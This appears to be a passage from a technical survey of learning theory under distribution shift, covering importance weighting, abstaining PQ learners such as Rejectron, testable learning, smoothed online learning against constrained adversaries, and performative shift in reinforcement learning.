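Balcan and colleagues extend the method to classes in which no function fits perfectly. The learner keeps every function whose training error is at most a tolerance ν, and predicts only where they all agree. Raising ν makes the learner less likely to discard a good function, but it also leaves more functions that can disagree, so the learner abstains more often. Each prediction is guaranteed to match every function the learner kept, but not the best function for Q if that function's training error was above ν.

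## What do examples from the test distribution add?

Unlabelled test examples show the learner which inputs to expect at test time, but not their labels. This is enough to pick a better predictor from a class that contains no perfect one. It also lets the learner recognise test inputs whose labels the training data do not determine, and decline to predict them. To learn those labels, it needs labelled examples from the test distribution Q, and in the worst case a small number of these does not reduce the amount of training data required.

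### Weighting the training data

When the class is misspecified, ERM favours common inputs, and importance weighting corrects this by giving each training case the weight w = Q/P. In a well-specified class with a fixed number of parameters, the weights only add noise.

The amount of noise depends on the average of w² under P, which equals the average of w under Q. If that average is 5, a weighted sample is roughly as informative as an ordinary sample from Q a fifth its size. The average never exceeds C and is often well below it. In the three-group clinic, the worst Q for C = 10 made chronic patients 4.4 times as common and rare-disorder patients 10 times as common. The average is then 5.6, so 10,000 labelled patients are about as informative as 1,800 drawn from Q. The average can also be finite when C is infinite. If the inputs are normal with variance 1, the average is 2.7 when their mean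 moves by 1 and about 8,100 when their mean moves by 3.

Even when the learner knows P and Q exactly, the number of labels it needs can grow with the density ratio. The earlier lower bound of Adil and Błasiok shows this for estimating the average of an unknown function under Q to within ε. That bound applies when the function can be anything, so a learner that knows the function's form may need far fewer labels.

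In practice the learner has to estimate the ratio too. One common way is to train a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier assigns an input an 80% probability of being a test input, the estimated ratio for that input is 4. Adil and Błasiok give the first guarantee for this method with logistic regression, when both distributions belong to the same exponential family, such as the normal distributions. The sample size in their bound grows as ε^(−8), so halving the error takes 256 times as much data.

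They also show that the learner can estimate P and Q separately and divide. Many researchers believed this was hopeless because small errors in the denominator can ruin the ratio. The approach works if the learner ignores training examples whose estimated ratio is above some threshold B, and if its estimate of P is about B times as accurate as its estimate of Q. They find that the standard guarantee for kernel mean matching, a popular method that chooses the weights directly, requires as much data as a cruder method without weights. The cruder method learns the function from the training data to within ε/B and averages its predictions over the test inputs. Kernel mean matching does better than this in practice, but the standard theory doesn't explain why.

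### Using test inputs without estimating the ratio

Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *TILT*, propose a method that never computes a ratio. The learner fits the sum of two functions, f and b, to the training labels by minimising

average over training examples of (f(x) + b(x) − y)² + λ·(average over test inputs of b(x)²),

and then throws b away and predicts with f. Where test inputs are rare, b can absorb the errors of f at little cost. Where they are common, the penalty keeps b small, so f has to be accurate by itself.

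In the two-predictor example, all of Q lies in a region containing 4% of the training inputs. The good predictor is off by 0.1 everywhere, and the bad one is off by 0.49 in the region and exactly right elsewhere. Let λ = 0.04 and let b be any function. Outside the region, b can cancel the good predictor's error without penalty, because no test inputs fall there. Inside it, the best b cancels half of either predictor's error. The resulting objective is 0.0002 for the good predictor and 0.0048 for the bad one, so the method picks the good one, whereas ERM picks the bad one.

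With unlimited data and an unrestricted b, the method minimises the risk under Q with each input weighted by 1/(1 + λ·Q/P). If the density ratio is at most C and λ = 1/C, every weight is at least 1/2, so the true risk under Q is at most twice the quantity the learner minimises. But the error from having only n labels scales as 1/(λ·n), which is C/n for this λ, so the factor C remains, as the lower bounds require. Inputs that never occur in training get weight zero, so the guarantee does not cover them.

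### Declining to answer when Q can be anything

For inputs that P never produces, the learner can only decline. In the setting that Goldwasser and colleagues call PQ learning, it gets n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled examples from Q, and it may decline to answer on individual inputs. It succeeds if, for all distributions P and Q and every true function in the class, with probability at least 1 − δ,

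(share of P on which it declines) + (share of Q on which it answers wrongly) ≤ ε.

Refusals are counted under P, even though the test cases come from Q, because no useful limit on refusals under Q can hold in general. If Q lies entirely outside the region covered by the training data, the learner should decline every test case. The limit under P prevents the learner from declining everything, and it carries over to Q to the extent that the two distributions overlap. If the density ratio of Q to P is at most C and the limit under P is ε, the learner declines at most C·ε of the test cases.

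Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows.

1. Run ERM on the labelled examples to get a classifier h.
2. Among the classifiers that agree with h on every training example, find the one that disagrees with h on the most test inputs not yet declined.
3. If it disagrees on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, decline from now on wherever the two classifiers disagree, and go back to step 2.
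4. Otherwise stop, and answer with h on all remaining inputs.

When the algorithm stops, h is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the test sample. The true function agrees with h on every training example, since both are correct there. If h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the remaining test inputs, the true function would be a candidate in step 2 and the algorithm would have continued.

The learner refuses few inputs from P because the region where it answers is simple and contains every training example. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds, and the region depends on only that many classifiers. A region that simple is unlikely to contain all n training examples and still miss much of P. The usual counting argument limits the missed fraction to about d/(ε·n), ignoring logarithms. Setting ε = √(d/n) makes this limit equal to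 ε and bounds both rates by about √(d/n).

For intervals on a line (d = 2) and 100,000 examples of each kind, the learner makes mistakes on at most 2.7% of the test sample and refuses at most 2.7% of cases from P, with 99% confidence. Halving these bounds takes about four times as much data, compared with twice as much for ERM without shift, where the error falls as d/n.

The learner can do the search in step 2 with ordinary ERM. It builds an artificial dataset that contains each training example n + 1 times with its correct label, and each remaining test input once with the opposite of h's label. ERM on this dataset finds the required classifier, because misclassifying even one training example adds more errors than misclassifying all the remaining test inputs.

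### Why the test inputs are necessary

The earlier learner of intervals that saw only 0s in training had to abstain almost everywhere, because the true interval could lie in any gap between training points. If P is uniform between 0 and 1, for example, 1,000 training examples leave 1,001 gaps, counting the two at the ends. Allowing a few mistakes doesn't help a learner without test inputs, because Q might lie entirely inside any gap where the learner doesn't abstain.

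When the learner sees the test inputs and ε = 5%, only gaps that hold more than 5% of those inputs matter, and there can be at most 19 of them. Even if an adversary picks the 19 widest gaps, they contain only about 9% of P on average. The learner can answer 0 in any other gap, because if the true interval is there, the mistakes affect at most 5% of the test inputs.

This also explains how the learner can cope with an adversary who has seen h. The version of the theorem that covers such an adversary has no Q. Instead, the adversary takes a sample from P and replaces as many of the inputs as it likes, knowing the training data, the true function and h. The learner moves last, by deciding where to decline. If the adversary finds one mistake and repeats it thousands of times, it creates the kind of cluster that step 2 detects.

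Goldwasser and colleagues tried this attack on a classifier for handwritten letters. They took one misclassified image of each letter and added 3,000 copies to the test set, each with a single pixel slightly changed. An existing method, which uses only training data to learn when to abstain, answered the copies and got them wrong. A simple method related to Rejectron trains a second model to tell training images from test images, and abstains on those that clearly belong to the test set. It avoided most of the mistakes while abstaining on few ordinary letters. The existing method did do well on a test set that mixed in capital letters, which look unusual individually.

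### Why the rate is only √(d/n)

No learner can improve on √(d/n) for every class, even if it knows P and Q exactly. For example, with d = 1, suppose there are 100 special inputs, each with probability 1/10,000 under P and 1/100 under Q, and the true function is 1 at exactly one of them. In a sample of 10,000, about 37 of the special inputs don't appear, and there is a 37% chance that the one with label 1 is among them. If it is, the learner must either decline on all 37, which make up 0.37% of P, or answer 0 on all of them, which is wrong on 1% of Q. Both rates are of order 1/√n. More unlabelled test inputs wouldn't help, since the learner already knows Q.

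Guarantees are weaker when labels are noisy or no classifier in the class is perfect. If the best classifier has an error rate of η under both distributions, Goldwasser and colleagues show that no learner can guarantee that its error rate under Q and its refusal rate under P will both be below √(η/8). For η = 1%, this is 3.5%. They also warn that the learner may refuse mostly on groups of people missing from the training data, in which case collecting better data is preferable to refusing to classify them.

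### How hard it is to compute the refusals

Rejectron relies on ERM for artificial data that perhaps no classifier in the class fits, and for many classes no efficient algorithm is known for that. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) shows that a weaker tool, a reliable learner, is enough. A reliable learner finds a classifier that almost never outputs 1 when the label is 0 and, among classifiers with that property, misses about as few 1s as possible, so it only has to handle noise on one side.

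The Slice-and-Dice algorithm first trains an ordinary classifier c. It then handles the inputs that c labels 0 separately from those that c labels 1. Among the inputs labelled 0, it looks for classifiers that output 1 on many test inputs and almost no training inputs, and declines to predict wherever one of them outputs 1. If c mislabels many of these test inputs, the true function is one such classifier, because it outputs 1 exactly where c is wrong, and c is rarely wrong on training inputs. The same argument works for the inputs labelled 1, with the labels reversed.

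The split matters because it can make the training and test inputs separable. Suppose the class is straight lines through the origin, the training inputs are a point and its reflection through the origin, and the test set adds another such pair. No line in the class separates the first pair from the second. But each half of the plane contains only one point from each pair, and a line in the class can separate those two points.

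Kalai and Kanade also prove the converse, that any efficient PQ learner yields an efficient reliable learner, so the two problems are equally hard up to polynomial factors. Their difficulty seems to lie between that of learning without noise and learning with arbitrary noise. Parity functions, which report whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd, are PQ-learnable, although several cryptographic systems depend on these functions being hard to learn from noisy labels. Conjunctions, which output 1 when every condition on a list holds, are easy to learn without shift. But an efficient PQ learner for them would make it possible to learn rules that join conjunctions with "or" efficiently, a problem that had been open for decades when the paper appeared.

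### Refusing the whole test sample

A learner could instead answer every test case or none. A classical bound suggests how to decide. Call the largest difference between P and Q in how often two classifiers in the class disagree the disagreement gap, and let λ again be the lowest sum of training and test error that any one classifier achieves. Then every classifier h in the class satisfies

error under Q ≤ error under P + disagreement gap + λ.

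This follows from comparing h with the classifier that achieves λ. Under Q, h can be wrong only where it disagrees with that classifier or where that classifier is wrong. The gap limits how much more often the two classifiers disagree under Q than under P. Under P, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong.

The learner can estimate the gap from unlabelled inputs and refuse the test sample if it is too large. However, all known algorithms for this take exponential time, even for linear classifiers. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, therefore ask for less. Their learner either refuses the whole test sample or accepts it and outputs a classifier. In a well-specified class it must meet two conditions:

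- **If it accepts**, the classifier's error under Q is at most ε, except with probability δ. This has to hold for every Q.
- **If Q = P**, it accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

A PQ learner can provide such a test. It declines few inputs when Q = P, so many refusals on the test sample show that Q differs from P. But running a PQ learner is often too slow. Klivans and colleagues get efficient algorithms by assuming that P has a known, convenient form, such as a standard normal distribution, while leaving Q arbitrary.

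One test compares moments, which are averages of products of the features. The learner refuses to predict if the moments of the test inputs up to some degree differ from those of P. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the training labels and uses the polynomial's sign as its prediction. This works for classes of functions that polynomials can approximate well from above and below. If the moments match, two polynomials that are close on average under P are also close on the test sample, because their squared difference is itself a polynomial.

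For a linear classifier with D features, this method takes time of about D^(1/ε²). Klivans and colleagues reduce the exponent to the order of log(1/ε), which for ε = 1% means about 5 instead of 10,000, ignoring constants. They treat two cases:

- **Both labels occur reasonably often in training.** The learner can locate the boundary very precisely. It then accepts if few test inputs fall in the region where the remaining plausible boundaries disagree.
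- **Almost every label is the same.** The boundary is far from the centre, and the learner can't tell in which direction. It outputs the common label everywhere, after checking enough moments to be sure that few test inputs lie far out in any single direction.

The first method wouldn't work in the second case. If the boundary is at distance √D from the centre, every input further out might lie beyond it. In high dimensions about half of P lies that far out, so the learner would have to refuse even when Q = P.

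If every possible boundary passes through the centre, the time is polynomial in D and 1/ε, and the method also tolerates labels that no linear classifier fits. Its error is then at most a constant times λ, plus ε. Klivans and colleagues prove that some dependence on λ is unavoidable. Some classes have no efficient test. For monotone functions of D bits, whose output never falls when a bit changes from 0 to 1, learning without shift takes time about 2^√D for a fixed accuracy, but any learner that meets the two conditions needs time exponential in D.

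The definition requires acceptance only when Q equals P exactly, so the learner may refuse because of a tiny, harmless shift. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) gives learners that accept moderate shifts, for classes that include decision trees and intersections of linear classifiers. These learners remove outlying test inputs until the moments of the rest are bounded. The same technique gives efficient PQ learners for such classes.

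### What unlabelled inputs can't show

The impossibility result of Ben-David and colleagues from the first section applies to any learner that has to answer every test case, no matter how many unlabelled inputs the learner has. The result has two forms, one for each of the last two terms in the classical bound.

In the first case, λ is small but the disagreement gap is large, as in the earlier example of intervals that lie outside the training range. Some interval makes no errors on either distribution, so λ = 0, but the test inputs look the same whichever interval is the true one.

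In the second case, the gap is small but λ is large, as in the example with the odd and even multiples. Any two cut-off rules disagree about equally often under both distributions, but the test labels may still be the opposite of the training labels. The learner can estimate the gap from its data but cannot estimate λ.

The density ratio is infinite in both examples, but Ben-David and Urner (2012) show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* that the problem can remain even when C = 2. Suppose there are a million inputs, all equally likely under P. A random half have label 1 and the other half have label 0. Q is uniform on the inputs with one of these labels, so each of them is twice as likely under Q as under P. The class has only two members, "always 1" and "always 0", and one of them makes no errors on Q.

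A learner can't tell from training data alone which constant is correct on the test distribution Q, because half the training labels are 1 whichever label Q's inputs have, and both constants have an error of 50% under the training distribution P. A learner that can output functions outside the class could memorise the labels, but it would have to see most of the million inputs.

Unlabelled test inputs help only if one of them also appears in the training sample, where its label gives the answer. With 1,000 examples from each distribution, the learner can expect one match, and with about 2,150 from each it finds at least one with probability 99%. Ben-David and Urner prove that no method can succeed with far fewer, since for N inputs every learner fails if its two samples together contain fewer than about √N examples. With 100 yes-or-no features, N is about 10^30, so the learner would need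 about 10^15 examples to choose between two constants.

If the learner knew Q exactly instead of having a sample from it, seven training examples would be enough. With probability above 99%, at least one has a non-zero weight, and its label shows which constant to choose. The hard part is estimating the density ratio. None of the earlier guarantees for imperfect classes applies, because neither constant is close to the true function at every input. The PQ guarantee doesn't apply either, since the true function isn't in the class.

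### Labelled test examples

In the last example, one labelled test point would have been enough. In general, a learner with enough labels from Q doesn't need P. For a well-specified class without noise, about d/ε labels from Q give an error of ε. The interesting question is to what extent a large sample from P can replace these labels.

Hanneke and Kpotufe (2019), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, answer it with a number κ called the transfer exponent. In the case without noise, it is the smallest κ for which every classifier in the class satisfies

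error under P ≥ constant × (error under Q)^κ.

A density ratio cap gives κ = 1, since the error under P is then at least 1/C times the error under Q. A larger κ allows classifiers with a small error under Q to have a much smaller error under P. With n_P labelled examples from P and n_Q from Q, the best achievable error under Q is on the order of min((d/n_P)^(1/κ), d/n_Q), up to logarithmic factors.

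For example, suppose the rules are cut-offs on inputs between −1 and 1, and the true cut-off is 0. Let Q be uniform and let P have density |x|, so that training examples are scarce near the cut-off. A cut-off that is wrong by t has an error of t/2 under Q but only t²/2 under P, so κ = 2. For 1% error under Q, the learner needs 0.02% error under P. It therefore takes about 50 training examples to match one test example at that target, and about 500 at a target of 0.1%.

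The formula takes the smaller of two errors, so combining the samples improves on using only the more informative one by at most constant and logarithmic factors. Hanneke and Kpotufe show that the learner can come close to this rate without knowing κ, and so without knowing which sample is more informative.

Dwork and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for their learner, which draws labelled data from k populations and is judged on an arbitrary Q against a benchmark set of predictors. They prove that a labelled sample from Q reduces the amount of data needed from the k populations by at most a constant factor, unless the sample is large enough to learn from Q alone. That takes on the order of d/ε examples if some benchmark predictor is perfect on Q and d/ε² if the test labels are noisy, where ε is the extra error allowed. For d = 100 and ε = 1%, that is about 10,000 examples in the first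 case and a million in the second, ignoring constants.

The reason is that a test example rules out few predictors if each is wrong only slightly too often. Suppose the class contains 2^100 wrong predictors, each of which errs on 1% of Q independently of the others. Each labelled test example eliminates only 1% of those that remain, so eliminating them all takes about 6,900 examples. After half that number, about 2^50 are left, and these must be ruled out using data from the other populations. In the example with two constants, one test label was enough because such a small class is easy to learn from Q alone.

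These worst-case results concern training, but a small labelled sample from Q is still useful for checking a finished predictor. With 738 labelled test cases, the learner can estimate the predictor's error rate under Q to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, whatever the values of C and d. This guarantee requires that the learner fix the predictor before seeing these cases and that the adversary not change Q afterwards.

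### The guarantees compared

The table covers classification with 0–1 loss. All rows except the third and fourth assume a well-specified class without label noise.

| What the learner sees | What it may refuse | What it can promise |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples from P | Nothing | Error at most C times the error under P, for every Q within the cap |
| Labelled examples from P | Single inputs | No mistakes under any Q, but possibly no answers either |
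| Labelled examples from P, and Q itself | Nothing | Error close to the lowest in the class, with a data requirement that grows with the density ratio |
| Labelled examples from P, unlabelled from Q | Nothing | Error at most the error under P, plus the disagreement gap, plus an unknown λ |
| Labelled examples from P, unlabelled from Q | Single inputs | Mistakes under Q and refusals under P both about √(d/n), for any Q |
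| Labelled examples from P, unlabelled from Q | The whole test sample | Error at most ε if it accepts, and acceptance if Q = P |
| About d/ε labelled examples from Q | Nothing | Error at most ε up to logarithmic factors, whatever P is |

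## What if the adversary chooses a new distribution every round?

A learner can learn from a labelled sample of the test distribution Q if Q stays fixed, but when the adversary can change Q after every test case, each label comes from a distribution the adversary may never use again. A learner that keeps updating can still make almost as few mistakes in the long run as the best predictor in its class. If it knows the distribution relative to which the density ratio is capped, a large ratio hurts it far less than it hurts a learner that trains once and stops.

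### The rules of the game

The learner and the adversary play T rounds. In each round:

1. The adversary, who has seen everything so far, picks a distribution Q. No event may be more than C times as likely under Q as under a fixed distribution P.
2. The learner sees one input drawn from Q and predicts its label.
3. The learner sees the correct label.

P, known as the base measure, now only limits the adversary and doesn't have to supply training data. Most papers use σ for 1/C and the name "smoothed online learning" for the subject. The cap can represent the adversary's imprecision. If the adversary aims at a number between 0 and 1, but random error spreads the input evenly over an interval of width 0.01, then C = 100 relative to a uniform P.

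The adversary also chooses the labels, which need not follow any rule, so a low error rate may be impossible. The goal is instead low regret, where regret is the number of mistakes the learner makes minus the number that the class's best predictor in hindsight makes on the same inputs. If that predictor is wrong in 30% of rounds, a learner with low regret is wrong in only slightly more than 30%.

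### Why even cut-off rules need the cap

Suppose the class is cut-off rules between 0 and 1, and the labels always fit some cut-off. Without a cap, the adversary can pick the middle of the interval where the true cut-off could still lie. Both labels are possible there, so the learner can do no better than guess at random, and half of the interval remains for the next round. The learner is wrong about half the time forever, although some cut-off makes no mistakes. The VC dimension of this class is only 1, but its Littlestone dimension, which is what matters in this game, is infinite. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on any deterministic learner while keeping the labels consistent with the class.

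*Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2020) points out that the cap limits how precisely the adversary can place inputs. Suppose P is uniform and the learner always puts its cut-off in the middle of the remaining interval. Each mistake at least halves the interval, so after k mistakes the next input lands in it with probability at most C/2^k. The expected number of mistakes over T rounds is then at most k + T·C/2^k, for any k. With C = 100 and 100,000 rounds, setting k = 24 gives fewer than 25 expected mistakes. Doubling C adds only one to this bound, because one more halving offsets it.

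### From finite classes to infinite ones

For a finite class of N predictors, the Hedge algorithm has regret of order √(T·ln N), even against an adversary with no cap. It gives each predictor a weight, lowers that weight after every mistake, and follows a random predictor, chosen with probability proportional to its weight.

Hedge needs a finite set of predictors, so for an infinite class the learner runs it on an ε-cover. An ε-cover is a set of predictors such that every member of the class disagrees with some member of the set on at most a fraction ε of P. A class with VC dimension d has an ε-cover of at most (41/ε)^d predictors. The learner's regret is at most Hedge's regret on the cover plus the number of rounds in which the best predictor in the class disagrees with the member of the cover that stands in for it.

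Under each Q, any one predictor disagrees with its substitute with probability at most C·ε, so they disagree in at most T·C·ε rounds on average. But nobody knows which predictor is best until the game ends, so the bound has to cover infinitely many pairs of predictor and substitute at once. If the adversary fixes all its distributions in advance, the inputs are independent and standard theory provides such a bound. The standard proof swaps individual inputs for fresh copies, which fails against an adaptive adversary because changing one input could change every later distribution.

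### Hiding the adversary's inputs among independent ones

Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021), in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, solved this problem with a coupling, which is a way of generating two random processes together. Suppose that in some round Q is uniform on a set S with probability 1/C under a uniform P. The coupling generates the round's input as follows:

1. Draw k inputs independently from P. Each lands in S with probability 1/C.
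2. If any of them land in S, pick one of those at random. It is uniformly distributed on S, just like a draw from Q.
3. If none do, which has probability (1 − 1/C)^k, draw an input from S directly.

This also works for every other Q within the cap, since each is a mixture of uniform distributions on sets at least as large as S. Over T rounds, the adversary's inputs are all among k·T independent draws from P, except with probability at most T·(1 − 1/C)^k. With C = 100 and 100,000 rounds, k = 1,600 makes this bound about 1%. In general, k has to be of order C·log T. The adversary's choice of S affects which draw the procedure picks but not the draws themselves, so they stay independent however the adversary reacts. The procedure is used only in the proof, and the learner doesn't run it.

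Adding inputs can't reduce the number on which two predictors disagree, so a predictor and its substitute disagree on no more of the adversary's inputs than of the k·T independent draws. Standard theory bounds the number of disagreements on those draws for all pairs at once. With ε of order d/(C·T), the disagreements add only a term of order d to the regret, up to logarithmic factors, and ln N for the cover is of order d·log(C·T/d).

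### How large the regret is

The resulting bound of Haghtalab and colleagues is, up to smaller logarithmic factors,

√(T·d·log(C·T/d)) + d·log(C·T/d).

They also prove that for some classes no learner can have regret below the order of √(T·d·log(C/d)), when d is at most C. One such class uses the range from 0 to 1, divided into C equal cells that are split into d groups. Each function is constant on each cell and follows a separate cut-off rule in each group. The adversary can put all of Q on any one cell, so it can play as if there were C points and no cap. By binary search, it can force about log₂(C/d) mistakes per group, so the Littlestone dimension is about d·log₂(C/d). A known theorem for games without a cap gives the lower bound, which holds even if the adversary fixes its distributions in advance.

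For d = 10 and 100,000 rounds, the main term of the upper bound, without its constant, is about 3,000 extra mistakes when C = 1, 3,700 when C = 100, and 4,300 (4.3% of the rounds) when C = 10,000.

The numbers are much lower if some predictor in the class fits all the labels. For that case, *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (Blanchard and Kpotufe, 2025) gives a bound of order d·log(C·T), or about 160 mistakes for C = 100.

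### Why C appears inside a logarithm

When a learner trains only once, moving the test to the region where its predictor is wrong can multiply its error by C, but in the repeated game the same move gives the learner labels from that region. The learner soon stops making avoidable mistakes there, and the adversary has to find another region that the learner hasn't learned yet. In the cut-off game, each mistake at least halves the region the adversary can use, so even a very large C allows only a few more mistakes.

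This doesn't protect the learner in any particular round. Suppose P is uniform, C = 100, and for 99,999 rounds every input lies between 0 and 0.01 and has label 1. The true cut-off could still be at 0.4 or at 0.6. If the adversary moves to inputs between 0.50 and 0.51 for the last round, the learner can only guess, just like one that trained only on inputs below 0.01 and faced a single test. One more mistake barely affects the regret, even if the last round is the one that matters most.

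The guarantee also assumes that the learner receives the correct label before the next round. This roughly holds for a spam filter whose users report mistakes at once, but not for a hospital that confirms its diagnoses months later.

### When the learner doesn't know P

Keeping C inside the logarithm also depends on knowing P, which the learner used to build its cover. With feedback but no knowledge of P, a large C weakens the guarantee much more.

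The cut-off game shows why. Before it starts, the adversary builds a list of K points by binary search, tossing a coin for each label. Each point is in the middle of the interval left by the ones before. P gives probability 1/C to an uninformative point with a known label and spreads the rest evenly over the list. The adversary works through the list in order. In each round, the next point comes up with probability (C − 1)/K, the most that the cap allows, and otherwise the uninformative point does. The learner can only guess the label of each new point, so it gets half of them wrong on average.

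With C = 100 and 100,000 rounds, the adversary can go through a list of about 3,100 points and force about 1,560 mistakes. If the learner knew P, it would know where all the points lie and could choose its cut-off to split the remaining probability in half. Its expected number of mistakes would then be below 25.

*Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning without Knowledge of the Base Measure* (Blanchard, 2024) gives a general lower bound on regret of order √(d·T·(C − 1)) for some class of each VC dimension d, as long as this is below T. The bound holds even when a function in the class fits every label. The paper's algorithm, R-Cover, doesn't need to know P or C. Its regret is of order √(d·T·C) for arbitrary labels, which matches the lower bound up to logarithms for any C not close to 1. For d = 10, C = 100 and 100,000 rounds, that is about 10,000 extra mistakes, compared with 3,700 when the learner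 knows P. For C = 10,000, R-Cover's regret bound equals the number of rounds, which is no better than the trivial bound.

In *Agnostic Smoothed Online Regression with Adversarial Responses*, Chen and Yu (2026) prove a similar result for squared loss. For linear predictors with at least two features, they find that regret grows as √T whenever C is above 1, but only as log T when C = 1, so even slight freedom to shift the inputs changes the rate. *Sequential Probability Assignment against Smoothed Adversaries with Unknown Base Measure* (2026) studies the same problem for learners that predict probabilities.

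### The cost of computing the predictions

Hedge has to store a weight for every predictor in the cover. A suitable ε for C = 100 and 100,000 rounds is 10⁻⁶, and with d = 10 the bound on the cover's size is then about 10⁷⁶. A practical algorithm would instead use ERM as a subroutine, since good ERM software often exists. Theorists call such an algorithm oracle-efficient. No oracle-efficient algorithm can succeed in general against an adversary with no cap.

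Running ERM on all past rounds fails when the labels are arbitrary. Suppose there is only one input, and the class contains "always 0" and "always 1". ERM predicts whichever label has been more common so far, and the adversary always supplies the other one. ERM is wrong in every round, while the better of the two hypotheses is wrong in about half of them.

Adding randomness solves this, because the adversary can no longer predict what the learner will do. *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Han and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm that adds made-up examples with inputs drawn from P and random labels, then runs ERM once per round on the real and made-up examples together. The algorithm's regret is of order √(d·T·√C). The paper also proves that any algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than √(d·C) has regret of at least order √(T·√(d·C))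 in the worst case, so a fast algorithm's regret can't depend only logarithmically on C.

When P is unknown, the learner can't draw made-up inputs from it. *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning* (Voitovych, Block and colleagues, 2026) gives a learner that instead attaches a fresh random number to each past input in every round. It then picks the predictor that minimises its past loss plus the sum of its predictions on past inputs, each multiplied by that input's random number. The learner needs one ERM call per round and doesn't have to know P, C or T.

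The proof uses a "surprise lemma", which limits how often a function chosen before the round can be large on the new input after being small on past inputs. In the cut-off example with unknown P, the adversary needed about 32 rounds to produce each such surprise.

| What the learner knows | Computation | Order of regret, up to logarithms | Growth when C rises from 100 to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
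| P | Unlimited | √(d·T·log(C·T/d)) | 1.15 times |
| P | One ERM call per round | √(d·T·√C) | 3.2 times |
| Neither P nor C | Unlimited | √(d·T·C) | 10 times |
| Neither P nor C | One ERM call per round | d·√(T·C) | 10 times |

The growth in the first row is for d = 10 and 100,000 rounds. It isn't known whether the extra factor of √d in the last row is necessary. *Oracle-Efficient Online Classification with Stochastic Inputs and Adversarial Outputs* (Buzaglo and Hazan, 2026) removes this factor with a very similar algorithm for C = 1, where the inputs are independent draws from an unknown P and only the labels are adversarial.

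### Which limits on the adversary make learning possible?

A density ratio cap is only one way to restrict the adversary. Blanchard and Kpotufe allow any set of permitted distributions and ask when regret can grow more slowly than T. For an adaptive adversary, their answer assigns levels to the data seen so far, given a tolerance ε:

- Data have level 0 if some function in the class fits them.
- Data have level k if some permitted distribution gives probability at least ε to inputs that could take either label and still leave data of level k − 1.

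The level measures how many more mistakes the adversary can aim for. Learning is possible exactly when the levels have a maximum for every ε above 0. If the labels fit the class, the learner can predict whichever label would leave the data at the higher level, so a mistake usually lowers the level. The expected number of mistakes is then at most of order ε·T plus the maximum level. For cut-offs with a uniform P, C = 100 and ε = 1%, the maximum is 13, but without a cap the levels have no maximum.

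An adversary who fixes its distributions in advance can be strictly weaker than one who adapts. For example, suppose the inputs are the nodes of a tree in which every node has infinitely many children, one for each number between 0 and 1. Each function is 1 along a single path down from the root and 0 elsewhere. The adversary may pick any node and draw one of its children uniformly at random. If it fixes its choices in advance, a random child almost never lies on any given path, so predicting 0 works. An adaptive adversary sees which child was drawn, labels it by a coin toss, and moves down to that child whenever the label is 1. The learner is then wrong half the time, even though the function for some path matches every label.

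For linear classifiers, Blanchard and Kpotufe prove that the same sets of distributions are learnable against both adversaries. They give one algorithm that works for all of these sets without knowing which one applies. When some linear classifier fits all the labels, the algorithm finds the regions where all remaining classifiers agree and gives each new input the label of the nearest region. On a line, this is the rule that puts the cut-off in the middle of the remaining interval.

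Blanchard, Shetty and Rakhlin (2026), in *Characterizing Online and Private Learnability under Distributional Constraints via Generalized Smoothness*, ask which sets of distributions make every class of finite VC dimension learnable. They prove that the exact condition is the existence of some P and some function ρ such that

Q(A) ≤ ρ(P(A)) for every event A and every permitted Q,

where ρ(p) goes to 0 as p does. The density ratio cap is the case ρ(p) = C·p. Suppose instead that P is a standard normal distribution and the adversary can move its mean by up to 1 in either direction. No finite C works for this P, but ρ(p) = 1.65·√p does.

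If the condition fails, then for some ε there are infinitely many separate regions, each of which has probability at least ε under some permitted distribution. The adversary can treat these regions as points on a line and play the binary search from the cut-off game. For example, the condition fails if the adversary can use the uniform distribution on any interval of length 1 along an infinite line. Each of these distributions is well spread out, but the line contains infinitely many intervals that don't overlap. But under a cap of C, at most C/ε separate regions can each reach probability ε.

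The learner also needs no limit on the adversary if it is compared with an easier benchmark. *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (Montasser, Shetty and Zhivotovskiy, 2025) uses the best predictor in the class under a stricter test, where a predictor is right only if it gives the correct label to every input within distance γ of the real one. The regret is then at most √(T·d·log(e·N/d)), where N is the number of balls of radius γ needed to cover the input space. For cut-offs between 0 and 1 with γ = 0.005, N is 100, and the learner makes at most about 750 more mistakes than this benchmark in 100,000 rounds. The adversary can still choose inputs right next to the true cut-off, but those now count as mistakes for the benchmark too.

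## What if the learner's own choices create the shift?

A test distribution can adapt to a predictor without any adversary, because people act on predictions and their actions affect which inputs come next. Suppose a delivery firm has equal amounts of data on 100 routes and a model that predicts travel times. The model is accurate for 99 routes but underestimates the other by an hour, which makes that route look the fastest. If the firm always takes the route with the shortest predicted time, it favors routes whose times the model underestimates, so an error that affected 1% of the training data now affects every trip.

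The same thing happens throughout reinforcement learning, where a learner takes a sequence of actions to collect as much reward as possible. The density ratio then depends on the environment and the data rather than on an opponent's limits.

### Predicting long-run reward

At each step the learner is in some state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r between 0 and 1, and moves to a new state s′. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Rewards t steps ahead count γ^t times as much as immediate ones, so with γ = 0.9 the total can't exceed 10. The value of a pair (s, a) is the expected total reward from taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards. True values satisfy the Bellman equation:

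value of (s, a) = average of [r + γ·(highest value of any action in s′)].

Replacing the true values on the right-hand side with an estimate f gives the Bellman backup of f. The true value function equals its own backup, so the learner looks for an f that nearly equals its own. This is a regression problem, with (s, a) as the input and r + γ·max f(s′, ·) as the label. The learner's policy then takes the action with the highest f.

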